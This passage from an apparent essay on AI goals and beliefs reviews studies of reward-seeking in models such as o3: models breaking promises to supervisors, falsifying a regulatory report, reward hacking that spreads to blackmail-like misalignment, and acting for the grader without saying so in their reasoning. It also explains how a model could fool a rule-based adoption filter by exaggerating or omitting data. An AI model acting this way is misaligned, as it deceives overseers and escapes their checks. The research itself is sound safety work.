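A better test would leave out descriptions of how AI systems behave. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) came closest to this. The study tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to do what its developers intend or whatever earns reward from the grader, the automated process that scores its answers. Both tendencies produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader.

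The researchers used documents about what the grader and other authorities prefer, and checked that these did not show models acting on those preferences. Otherwise, a model could have changed its behaviour simply by copying the examples. In one experiment, they trained two copies of the same model on opposite claims. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks regardless of the consequences while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are reversed.

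Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although it needed the tool to complete its coding task. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a capabilities training run with no safety training. The table shows how often the copies broke their promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
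|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points later. The difference was also much larger later in training in a second test, which gave the model a reason to falsify a regulatory report.

Further experiments used preferences with no moral significance, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during o3's training, while the outcomes of conflicts between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. Models that another group had trained to reward hack were also more sensitive to the grader. In one test of coding style, beliefs about the grader shifted behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the ordinary gpt-oss-120b and 86 in its reward-hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, the shifts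 were 2 and 15 points.

These results fit triggering better than the other two explanations. Models with different training histories received the same information and responded very differently, as the two robots did when they looked into the same empty refrigerator. Imitation can't easily explain why a document about quotation marks affects a reward-hacking model more than other models, since the document doesn't describe how any model behaves. Imitation is harder to rule out in the honesty experiment, because those documents describe situations much like the test, in which an agent could gain by secretly breaking a rule.

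If the information were enough by itself to motivate a model, the early version of o3 should have responded about as strongly as the late one, provided it had absorbed the documents equally well. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the late version was better at absorbing or recalling the documents, and concluded that this did not adequately explain the difference. A defender of motivating beliefs could still say that the late version understood the information more fully, but would need evidence of this other than the behaviour itself.

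The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it saw any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing therefore gave it no new goal, and learning that the grader rewards honesty mostly stopped the behaviour. The simplest explanation is that it was already pursuing reward, and the documents changed its view of how to get it. The definition at the start of this section would count that as a new goal if the change from breaking promises to keeping them happened in enough situations. So behaviour across situations isn't enough to show a new goal unless we can also rule out a more general goal that stayed the same.

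A model's goals can also combine with its beliefs to produce unexpected behavior. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law requires a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. From its behavior alone, the model would have seemed to want to obey the law. The main experiments therefore always set two authorities against each other.

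Tests have only partly validated the method. Højmark and colleagues tried it on models trained to please a known authority. It correctly identified the models that favoured the grader and the leadership, but in three of four tests the model meant to favour users slightly favoured the grader. The o3 results also come from a single training run, and the researchers didn't broadly check whether the documents had changed the models in unrelated ways.

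### A belief that did not guide later learning

The experiments so far mostly inserted claims about what happens or what someone rewards. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) inserted something closer to a belief about what is good, namely that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find and fix weaknesses.

Models that learn to reward hack can become misaligned in other ways, such as blackmailing people or framing a colleague. Developers can largely prevent this wider misalignment by stating in the training prompt that reward hacking is acceptable in this case. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether a model that already believed this would be protected without the statement.

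Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents meant to teach it a belief about reward hacking. The model then passed every check of whether it held the belief. It defended reward hacking in debate, applied the idea to related tasks, and judged its own reward hacks more favourably than the original model did. The researchers next rewarded it for passing the tests on 103 coding problems. The tests were wrong, so the model could pass them only by cheating.

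The belief did not protect the models against misalignment. On a combined misalignment score from 0 to 1, the reward-hacking models with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Stating in the prompt that hacking was acceptable did reduce misalignment, even in models with the documents. Jose and Stastny think the documents couldn't override an association between reward hacking and bad behaviour that the model had learned in pretraining, and may even have strengthened it.

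A second experiment used an association that the model didn't already have. About 19,000 documents described reward hackers as consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Training on these documents or learning to reward hack had little effect by itself on the model's answers to ethical questions, but a model that did both became clearly more consequentialist.

Imitation explains this well. The model had learned what reward hackers are like, but that description had an effect only after the model became a reward hacker. If the information had been a motive, it should have had some effect earlier. One could also call this triggering with the usual roles reversed, because the documents supplied the disposition and the later training activated it.

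Both experiments used one model and one set of coding problems, so they may not show how larger models would respond. They do show that a model's statements about what is acceptable are weak evidence of what further training will lead it to pursue. This is discouraging for designers who hoped that a machine would act on the moral claims it endorses, although someone who thinks beliefs can motivate can say that the model never really believed those claims.

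### The comparison that would separate the explanations

To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to vary the documents and the model's existing tendencies independently. One set of documents could contain only facts about what graders reward, and a matching set could contain only descriptions of how AI systems behave. Models with and without a measured tendency to please graders would each receive one set, and the tests would use situations unlike those in the documents. The explanations make different predictions:

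| Explanation | Do facts change a model that doesn't try to please graders? | Do facts change a model that does? | Do descriptions of behaviour have more effect than facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | yes | yes | no |
| Triggering | no | yes | no |
| Imitation | no | no | yes |

Højmark and colleagues ran much of the part involving facts. Their results look most like the second row, although even their least sensitive models may have had some tendency to please graders. Tice and colleagues used descriptions of behaviour, and Hu and colleagues mixed descriptions with facts. None of these experiments gave the same models both kinds of document separately.

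Even the full comparison would not rule out a Humean explanation. A model that has learned to continue text by every kind of writer probably has at least a faint disposition towards almost anything. If learning certain facts changed the behaviour of a model that had seemed indifferent to graders, a Humean could say that the facts had triggered a tendency too weak to measure. This would again appeal to an undetected desire, but researchers could at least put a limit on its strength. If a tendency that never showed up in thousands of tests suddenly controlled most of a model's choices, it would be hard to see what positing a prior desire added to the explanation.

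### Putting explicit rules around a model

A designer who can't identify a model's goals can keep the decision about which goals to adopt outside the model. Agiollo and Omicini favour designs that retain explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, and they warn of "eliminativism", Ricci and colleagues' term for the tendency to discard such concepts once a learned model performs well without them. They also point out that many agents built on language models keep a written description of their surroundings, which can serve as a set of beliefs even if the designers never call it that.

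*Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) describes a design in which a language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but explicit rules decide what the agent does with them. An adoption filter determines when a candidate goal becomes an intention, for example only after a feasibility check or a person's approval. An execution monitor checks whether conditions still support the intention, and a reconsideration policy determines when the agent should plan again. This design lets a learned component do much of the planning, whereas BOID derived both goals and plans from rules.

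Nowaczyk's example is an agent that looks after the batteries of a fleet of self-driving service vehicles:

1. An alert reports that a vehicle is too hot, and the goal manager creates the task of diagnosing it.
2. The language model suggests that fast charging in hot weather has unbalanced the battery cells. It proposes to fetch detailed temperature data, simulate the battery and, if the risk is high, run the vehicle at reduced power.
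3. A verifier compares the suggestion with known kinds of failure and checks that the plan follows the operator's policy.
4. Another component checks the details of each command and runs the simulation.
5. If the predicted risk is above a fixed limit, a supervisor component authorises the reduction in power, which a person can reverse.

If any check fails, the agent leaves the vehicle alone and calls a person.

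If every action has to pass through these rules and the rules are sound, the agent can't adopt a goal they forbid or use a tool without permission, whatever the model is disposed to pursue. The agent also keeps a log, so an engineer can trace the reduction in power back to an alert, a prediction and a rule, much as one could trace a goal in BOID.

Checking a plan against the rules doesn't show why the model proposed it. The late version of o3 usually kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, but broke it most of the time under the opposite belief. A filter that examined only its actions in the first case would find nothing wrong. Two acceptable plans may also serve different ends, and the filter will allow the model to always propose the one that suits an aim of its own.

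A greater weakness is that adoption rules depend on beliefs, some of which the model supplies. If a rule adopts the goal of reducing power whenever the risk is high, a model could trigger that goal by exaggerating the risk, without proposing anything forbidden. It could also prevent the goal from being adopted by leaving out a worrying temperature reading. Nowaczyk's agent partly avoids this by running a separate simulation, but that helps only if the simulation's input data don't come from the model. Many claims, such as what a customer meant by an email, have no independent check of this kind.

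Reading the model's written reasoning helps, but it isn't enough. In tests designed to reveal an interest in the grader, Højmark and colleagues found that the two o3 versions reasoned about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in some cases the models acted to please the grader without mentioning it in their reasoning.

Monitoring a model's internal activity may reveal more than reading its output. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which a monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was representing a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader in another model, Claude Fable 5, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward, so the representation had been influencing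 its behaviour. But this result does not distinguish a belief about how to get reward from a desire for reward, since either could have this effect.
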